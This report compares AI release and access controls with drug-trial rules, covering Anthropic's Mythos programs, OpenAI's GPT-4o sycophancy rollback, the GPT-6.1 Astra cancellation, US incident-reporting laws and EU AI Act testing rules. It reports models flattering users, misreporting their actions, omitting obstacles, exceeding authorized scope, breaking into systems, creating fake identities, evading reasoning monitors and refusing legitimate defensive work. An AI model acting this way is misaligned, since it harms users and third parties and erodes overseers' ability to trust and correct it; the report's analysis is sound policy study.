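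The US government had been discussing tests of Mythos Preview with Anthropic and considering an executive order on testing models before release, MeriTalk reported. In June it barred foreign nationals from using two newer models: Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

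### From a list of partners to an application form

Anthropic next looked for ways to share the model's results without giving users direct access to it. From August, its business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, but could not ask it to write an attack. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behavior happens when users can steer a model directly. Restricting what customers can ask for is more precise than restricting access to a list of approved companies, because it lets many more people benefit while blocking the most dangerous uses.

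In October the company moved its Glasswing partners into an expanded program with published criteria. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level of access | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized test break-ins, writing attack code | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
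| Specialized | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

All applicants must verify their identity and describe their security work. For Red Team access, they also need evidence of competence, such as professional certifications, and background checks on staff. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. It reserves the right to withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

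Anthropic never intended to make Mythos Preview generally available. Fable 5 brought much of its ability to the public after about two months, but Mythos was still restricted in November, when Anthropic released version 5.2 to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. By then the company was restricting who could use the model without its full safeguards, and the limit on everyone else's use depended on how well those safeguards worked.

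Opinions differed on whether the original limit was necessary. Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, found the danger credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off, although he had strongly criticized the release of Anthropic's browser agent. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* was more skeptical. It compared the launch to 2019, when OpenAI publicized the dangers of GPT-2 while withholding it, and the world then adapted to much stronger models. A company can gain publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell, but Anthropic had specific flaws to show, and developers had already fixed the ones it described in detail. The feared harm from GPT-2 was large amounts of convincing false text.

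### Who got GPT-6 Astra's strongest functions

OpenAI restricted certain functions of GPT-6 Astra but soon released the rest. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. In one test, it found two unknown flaws and used them together.

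OpenAI gave full access to these abilities to a small group of "alpha testers", people and organizations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access program. The company declined to name them, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The company set no end date for the limit on the strongest functions. It planned to open them to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the safeguards were neither too loose nor too strict. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported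 that two months later the company also restricted a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers at first.

Restricting a model's functions lets most people use it for harmless work, but it also lets anyone attack the safeguards around a dangerous model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. With millions of users, OpenAI cannot rely on refusals alone. It had other protections, including software that monitors for misuse, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed in practice.

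### Choosing people for their trustworthiness

Trials exclude people whom a drug might harm and include people whose reactions researchers need to study. Anthropic and OpenAI excluded people because of what those people might do to others, much as licensing rules for explosives do. A small hospital's technicians were in no special danger from Mythos Preview, and they may have needed its help more than Microsoft did.

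The two kinds of limit therefore need different justifications. An age limit makes sense as long as a product is harmful to minors. A limit like Anthropic's mainly gives defenders time, and its value shrinks as rivals catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI announced Astra three months later. The time is useful only if defenders repair their systems before it runs out. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

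The exclusion also hurts some of the people it is meant to protect. When OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. Those models refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model, Forlini reports. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra's limits would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI has also written that advanced defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

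Unequal access is easier to defend when people without access also benefit. If the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who would never have qualified for Mythos. The argument is weaker for software that only one organization uses, since nobody else will repair it. Early access could also give security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, an advantage over smaller rivals. Anthropic has offered credits and donations to open-source projects, which helps with the cost, but Anthropic still chooses who benefits.

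Drug companies have similar discretion outside trials, since the FDA cannot make them supply an unapproved drug. Within a trial, however, an ethics board reviews the written criteria for taking part. Anthropic has published its criteria since October, but neither its program nor OpenAI's has an equivalent board. OpenAI also refuses to name its testers, which makes its choices hard for outsiders to check. Government approval is not necessarily an improvement. In June, it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the officials who had restricted its models, and a good review process would have told the company this at the start.

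Trusted users also don't represent the wider public, much as men didn't represent all patients. Professional security teams can show how well a model finds flaws, but not how criminals would use it after a public release. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by planning to test its new safeguards first on a less dangerous model, where a failure would do less harm.

It is harder to learn how small organizations would cope when the only partners are a few large ones. A report of 500 flaws is useful to a company with a big security department, but it might overwhelm a town's water utility with two technicians. Anthropic's June expansion added water and healthcare organizations, but it favored those whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. Including a few small utilities and hospitals, with experts to help them, would have shown what they need before attackers gained the same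 abilities.

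## GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra: one model update withdrawn, one model never released

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o days after releasing it to ChatGPT users. In September 2026 it cancelled another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before the planned launch. Both decisions look right in retrospect. No regulator ordered either one, and OpenAI itself ran the tests, judged the results and decided when to act.

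### Five days in April 2025

GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT when OpenAI began rolling out an update to it on Thursday, April 24. Everyone had the update by the end of Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

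OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. About five days passed from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback.

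OpenAI did not publish how many people used the faulty version. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the faulty version probably reached well over 100 million people, compared with the few thousand exposed to a drug in a phase 3 trial.

### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal helped to weaken the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially concluded that the combination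 may have caused the sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, in which the model answers prepared questions. The results generally looked good. None of these tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior discourage it and some of the company's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The group seemed to like the new version. But one of the measures in such tests is the thumbs-up rating, which had helped cause the fault, so a flattering model was likely to do well. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI needed a different measure, such as how often the model endorsed a plainly bad plan.

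OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before launch, and a few reported that this one "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favorable numbers, and it released the update. A week later, it wrote that this had been "the wrong call."

The decision was less careless than it now looks, since a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, so only the testers could have caught it. The FDA can treat missing information as a reason to wait in a drug trial, but OpenAI did not do so here.

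Users could not protect themselves either. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it, and its release notes had little detail about the changes. People who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice therefore did not know that the model had changed. OpenAI admits it had paid too little attention to this use.

### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second account, on May 2, it disclosed the testers' doubts and set out changes to its release process. It planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it also planned an "alpha" phase in which users could opt in to try a model before launch.

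OpenAI's most important promise was to block a launch over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and even if the A/B tests looked good. Before that, it had used tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) mainly to track progress, while its blocking tests focused on malicious users.

OpenAI carried out at least part of this. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from a sycophancy test, on which the new model scored roughly a third as high as GPT-4o. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI also took the commitment on deception seriously. It is less clear whether the opt-in phase ever happened. The "alpha testers" of GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions were not part of such a phase, because OpenAI selected them for their work on critical infrastructure and ordinary ChatGPT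 users could not volunteer.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this the same day (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), drawing on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reported that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had and had not taken. It was also worse at staying within its authorized scope. It would proceed without asking permission, and at times it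 tried to use outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe.

These faults are more dangerous together, because a user can often repair the damage when an agent oversteps but accurately reports what it did. If the agent emails a customer without permission and omits this from its summary, the user may not find out until the customer replies.

Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's scores or the level it had to reach. It is also unclear who made the final decision. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization.

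Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. Both descriptions are partly right. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), OpenAI gave up on this version but said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The decision did not cover the whole 6.1 series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, is a safety report on a sibling model and has sections on respecting warnings and on deceiving users.

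Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one making it. Some customers promised to switch to Anthropic in response, and the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A company under more financial pressure might have released the model. Jackson considers the suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

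Keeping a model from the public also does not protect everyone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing. Unlike a drug stored in a laboratory, an agent with internet access can harm third parties before it is released.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra changed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation became public, and compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released. Part of the comparison used alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests, especially those of agents' work. OpenAI had therefore probably reversed much of the decline seen in GPT-6.1.

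However, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. For example, an agent might be unable to open one of ten files a user asked it to check, then report its conclusions without mentioning that file. This is a failure of honest reporting, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The new decline may have been much smaller, or OpenAI may have judged it less serious than claiming to have done work that the model never did. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the model met OpenAI's standard for release or OpenAI lowered that standard.

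The tests may also have become less informative. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading while the dangers grow, a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is a step backward. His argument depends on how much the model changes its behavior when it recognizes a test, which is hard to measure because the model may recognize that measurement as a test too.

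### Were these stopping rules?

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a trial's stopping rules is its Preparedness Framework, which includes a "Critical" level of cyber ability. In August 2026 the company slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Reaching the Critical level did not rule out a release, and OpenAI released the model in September with limits on its strongest functions.

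| Decision | Was the trigger written beforehand? | Who judged whether it was met? | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | No, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy | OpenAI, using feedback from users | No |
| GPT-6 Astra slowdown, August 2026 | Yes, in the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Partly, but OpenAI can revise the framework |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation, September 2026 | Partly, as a promise to block launches over deception | OpenAI | Only as a public promise |

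Drug companies also write their own stopping rules, but they must show them to outsiders before a trial starts, and normally before changing them. An AI company can usually just publish a new version, which is a bigger weakness than OpenAI having written its own rules. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, Axios reports. It argued that a pause by one developer could leave less careful rivals in the lead. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it also shows why a voluntary stopping rule is least dependable when following it would put the company behind its rivals.

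Independent measurement matters because two reasonable tests of the same model can give very different impressions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks go beyond their intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But on the day news of GPT-6.1's cancellation broke, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked without permission at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Jackson recounts that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

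Both results may be correct, because the two tests posed different tasks and the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Still, a stopping rule based only on OpenAI's test would not have raised concern about GPT-6 Astra. Because the results disagree, "worse than GPT-6 Astra" is also an unreliable standard for judging later models.

Outside testers can find faults in time for a company to fix them. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening when the separate filtering software was switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a backup layer. SecureBio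 delivered its final report four days before the launch. SecureBio influenced the product, but it only advised OpenAI, which decided whether to release the model.

### What people lost when GPT-4o was gone

Restoring the old GPT-4o in April 2025 disrupted users very little, since they had used the new version for only a few days. Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. OpenAI took it out of ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users protested. Some had built their work around the model, while others described it as a friend or companion and said they were grieving. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

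OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The removal drew renewed protests. By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives who later killed themselves.

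The warmth that some users missed was closely related to the fault that OpenAI had tried to correct. Their distress shows that withdrawing a model can harm people and that a company should plan for this. It is weak evidence that the model was good for them, since people can also become attached to something that harms them. Doctors reduce the dose of some drugs gradually because stopping suddenly is dangerous. A company could similarly give notice, let users export their conversations and direct vulnerable users to human help, unless the danger is so urgent that it has to switch the model off at once.

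Withdrawing an agent can also leave tasks unfinished. If a company shuts down an agent that is moving a firm's records to a new system, the records may end up split between the old system and the new one. The company can reduce this damage by letting the agent finish harmless tasks while refusing new ones. Withdrawal is easier in the first weeks, before people have reorganized their work or private lives around a product, so a company has good reason to look hardest for faults then.

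### What companies must report in California and New York

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, creates a similar duty from January 1, 2027.

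| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

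In California, the deadline drops to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. The ordinary report includes the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

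- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

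A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an AI without meaningful human oversight. The last category excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. New York's definition is similar.

These definitions would not have covered the GPT-4o update, even if the law had existed then, because flattering users is not on the list. They probably would not have covered the test results that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra either. Jackson writes that when OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. California's deadline might not have applied to that incident, because unauthorized data access that injures nobody does not clearly fit any of the four categories. In a drug trial,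 by contrast, a single patient's serious and unexpected reaction can trigger the 15-day reporting deadline.

Public records do not show how many reports California has received, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymized annual summaries starting in January 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report candidly, and it keeps details of security flaws from criminals. But users of a faulty model may learn nothing from the reporting system, much as families considering Elevidys did not hear about the third death when the FDA did. No company has yet had to file a report in New York, where the reporting duty has not begun.

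Neither law lets officials order a company to withdraw a model. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped it. SB 53 can put some indirect pressure on companies. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and California's attorney general can seek a fine if they do not. A company that wrote a clear stopping rule into its framework would therefore risk a fine for ignoring it. But it could also write a vague rule, or change the rule and publish its reasons, and a $1 million fine would not deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model.

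The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to an article republished by Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants Congress to pass it this year. The ability is necessary, but companies that run their models on their own servers largely have it already. OpenAI took about three days to recognize that it should restore the old GPT-4o, then one day to restore it.

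## Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act: trial rules written into AI law

Under Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act, a company that wants to try a "high-risk" AI system on people before putting it on the market must first get an authority's approval and, normally, each participant's consent. These rules have applied since August 2, 2026, and some of their wording comes almost directly from EU law on drug trials. A general-purpose agent sold as a beta usually falls outside them because it is already on the market and is not classed as high-risk.

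Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device or an elevator, that is covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

### From the testing plan to the recall

Suppose a company has built software that ranks job applicants and wants to try it with three employers before selling it. The company first writes a testing plan. According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the plan describes the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring.

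The plan goes to the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products on sale are safe and legal. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law forbids this. The FDA also has 30 days to review an IND, but many of the European authorities are new. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing other parts of the Act. An understaffed authority could let a plan be approved without reading it.

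The company also registers the test in an EU database. *Annex IX* of the Act requires an identification number, contact details, descriptions of the system and the test plan, and a note of any suspension or termination. The test may last up to six months. To extend it by up to six more, the company only has to notify the authority beforehand and explain why it needs the time.

The remaining conditions, set out in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, concern the people involved. The employers must know what they are joining and sign an agreement on who is responsible for what. Qualified staff with the authority to intervene must oversee the test. Participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability must be "appropriately protected", but the article does not explain what that means.

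Each applicant must consent before taking part. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the company has to explain the purpose and length of the test, the right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for a result to be reversed. It must date and document the consent and give the applicant a copy. Leaving must not disadvantage anyone, so the employers need another way to assess people who don't want the software to rank them. Some applicants who would rather refuse will probably agree for fear of looking difficult.

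The employers must also be able to reverse or disregard the software's output, which is simple while a vacancy is open but much harder once they have hired someone else.

The company must report any "serious incident" under Article 73. This includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company generally has 15 days to report after it learns of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It must report sooner if it has already established a likely link between the incident and its system.

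The company must also fix the problem immediately, suspend the test until it does, or end the test and recall the system. The authority can inspect without warning, and under Article 76 it can suspend or end a test itself. California's and New York's incident-reporting laws give officials no such power.

### The same clauses in drug law

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014) governs drug trials in all member states. The table compares its main conditions with those of the AI Act.

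| | AI Act | Clinical Trials Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | National authority, normally including by silence after 30 days | Each country concerned; if one misses its deadline, the lead country's scientific conclusion stands |
| Ethics review | Only if another law requires it | Always |
| Form of consent | Dated and documented | Written, dated and signed, after an interview |
| Information for participants | Includes "possible inconvenience" | Includes risks, benefits, alternatives and compensation |
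| Data after withdrawal | Participant can have personal data deleted | Sponsor can keep using data it already has |
| Vulnerable people | "Appropriately protected" | Separate conditions for children, adults unable to consent, and pregnant or breastfeeding women |
| Length | Six months, plus six | Set in the protocol |
| Deadline for reporting a death | 10 days | 7 days, if the drug is suspected and the reaction was unexpected |
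| Paying for injuries | Ordinary liability law | Ordinary liability law, plus insurance or a similar scheme |
| Results | Company notifies the authority | Sponsor publishes a summary, normally within a year |

The AI Act and the EU Clinical Trials Regulation both let participants leave "without any resulting detriment and without having to provide any justification". The AI Act evidently draws on the medical text, so the differences between the two laws are more likely to be deliberate.

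The drug regulation requires sponsors to explain a trial's risks and inconveniences, while Article 61 mentions only inconvenience. An authority could still insist on a description of the risks, because Article 61 requires the information to be "relevant". Anthropic told the first users of its browser agent more about the danger of prompt injection than Article 61 expressly requires.

The right to have data deleted protects privacy but can distort a trial's results. Suppose software treats 100 of 1,000 applicants unfairly, and half of those 100 leave and have their data deleted. If nobody else leaves, the remaining data will show 50 unfair results among 950 people, or about 5%, when the true rate was 10%. The people treated unfairly have the most reason to leave, but the company needs their data most. It could reduce the problem by keeping an anonymous record of how many people withdrew and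 any reasons they chose to give.

The lack of a compulsory ethics review is a more serious gap. Article 60 leaves in place any review that other laws require, and a university or hospital may have its own rules, but a software company working with three employers may well not be subject to any such requirement. The authority would still check the plan, but no independent committee would have to consider whether the test is fair to participants or whether anyone is likely to learn anything from it. The Act also doesn't require stopping rules, a small first group, or a limit on the number of participants, so although a plan has to describe its population, it could include 100,000 people on the first day.

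The AI Act is stricter than drug law in that it sets a fixed time limit on testing and requires the effects to be reversible. The Clinical Trials Regulation has no fixed time limit, and it could not require reversible effects because an infusion cannot be undone. Both limits make sense for software, since a beta can otherwise go on indefinitely and many of a computer's decisions can be reversed.

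### Police tests without consent

The Act makes one exception, which lets police test a system on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on those people, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards.

If a system looks for wanted people in a crowded station, asking every passerby for consent would defeat the purpose. To comply, the police would probably have to run the system without acting on its matches, since stopping an innocent person because of a false match is a negative effect. This would greatly reduce the danger. But a person who never learns of a test cannot withdraw from it or complain about it, and deleting the data may also remove the proof that something went wrong. Police tests also go into a non-public section of the database.

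Drug law allows trials without prior consent in emergencies, such as when patients are unconscious, if there is a prospect of direct benefit to the patient. The researchers must then seek consent as soon as they can. The AI Act's exception to consent does not require anyone to inform people afterwards.

The exception fits the stated purpose of the testing regime. *Recital 141*, part of the Act's official explanation, begins with the aim of speeding up the development and sale of high-risk systems, and presents consent and supervision as guarantees that this requires. The rules on investigational drugs, by contrast, grew out of injuries to patients. A law written to help companies test may reasonably set lighter conditions, but this one also lets companies choose not to use its testing regime.

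### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus entered into force three days after its publication on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III, but the Omnibus extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices and toys. Other laws on testing these products still apply, so a company with an AI medical device cannot use Article 60 to avoid the rules on clinical studies.

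A new Article 60a covers the products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and trains. The Omnibus also moved machinery into that section. Member states may allow tests of high-risk AI in these products if they first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The company and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Most of the conditions in Article 60 still apply, including consent, but the requirements to register the test and to make outputs reversible do not. Dropping the reversibility requirement was probably unavoidable, since some actions, such as a car's braking, cannot be undone.

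Consent is also of limited use on a public road. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, the Act defines a test "subject" as a person who participates in the test. A passenger in a self-driving car clearly participates, but it would be odd to say the same of a pedestrian crossing in front of it, who could be hurt just as badly. Collecting signed consent from every such pedestrian would also be impossible.

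Companies can also test in a regulatory sandbox, which the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) describes as a controlled framework for developing and testing a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* calls participation potentially "very complex and challenging" and presents Article 60 as the alternative. According to SpringLex's *Article 76*, the authority supervising a sandbox also checks that real-world tests there comply with Article 60. However, it may waive the time limit and, surprisingly, the clause on vulnerable people.

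Member states now have until August 2, 2027, a year longer than before, to open their sandboxes. The Commission's AI Office may also open a sandbox for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would generally include agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether a beta agent is already on the market

The Act defines placing a system on the market as "the first making available" of it in the EU. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The definition doesn't depend on whether the maker thinks the product is finished. A browser agent offered to paying European subscribers as a beta is therefore on the market from its first day, and a free public preview from a commercial AI company almost certainly is too.

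Calling a product a "beta" does not by itself exempt it from the Act. The exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes testing in real-world conditions. Such testing does not count as placing a system on the market if it meets all the conditions of Article 60 or of the sandbox rules. For a high-risk system, the company needs the plan, the approval and the consents.

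A browser agent, however, is usually not high-risk. The classification depends on its intended purpose, which the maker defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An agent sold for handling email and shopping is not on the Annex III list, but the same agent would be if the company advertised it to employers for ranking job applicants. A customer who uses a general agent to rank job applicants can become legally responsible for it as the provider. The original maker must then help the customer with information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

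The typical beta agent is on the market and is not high-risk, so Articles 60 and 61 do not apply to it. Its maker needs no testing plan, approval or informed consent under these rules. A small pilot with a few unpaid, invited testers is harder to classify because it may not amount to commercial supply. But if the agent has no high-risk purpose, Article 60 would not cover that pilot either.

Testing a program that suggests which applicants to interview requires every applicant's consent, but testing an agent that can send messages from someone's account and spend their money has no such requirement. This difference is strange, but defensible if the list is meant to protect people from decisions by employers, banks and officials they cannot easily avoid, since users choose an agent for themselves. That defense doesn't cover the people who receive the agent's emails, because they didn't choose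 it.

Adding agents to the list would not be enough, because the conditions suit software that gives advice. Article 60 requires that a system's "predictions, recommendations or decisions" can be reversed and disregarded. An employer can ignore a ranking of job applicants, but if an agent emails confidential information, the disclosure can't be reversed once the recipient has read it. An agent could meet the condition only if its maker restricted it, for example by holding each message for an hour or having the user approve it, which would be sensible for a first test anyway.

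The EU has some power over ordinary agents. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems built on their maker's own general-purpose model. It can demand access to a system, inspect the company's premises and have the system withdrawn from the market. Article 55 of the Act also requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The AI Office's powers go further than a reporting law, but it needs legal grounds to use them, and they generally apply after the public has the product.

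### Few reasons to apply before December 2027

Even makers of high-risk systems have little reason to use Article 60 yet. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms that the testing rules began to apply on August 2, 2026. The main requirements for selling a high-risk system were due to apply to Annex III uses on the same day, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, they now apply from August 2, 2028.

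An approved test mainly helps a company by letting it try its system on people before the system meets those requirements. Until the requirements apply, the company can sell the system without such a test, as if the FDA had set up the IND procedure sixteen months before banning the sale of unapproved drugs. The maker of the applicant-ranking software could put it on the market today without an approved plan or the consents required by Article 61, although data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

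The Act also gives makers a reason to sell early, because a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Under the Omnibus, selling a single unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. AI agents change so often that they might soon lose this exemption, but a stable scoring program could keep it for years.

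The guidance is also incomplete. Article 60 requires the Commission to specify what a testing plan must contain, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. On November 10, 2026, the Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes that also refer to real-world tests inside them, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). The separate rules on testing plans could still fill some of the gaps, for example by requiring every plan to include stopping rules and a limit on the size of the first group.

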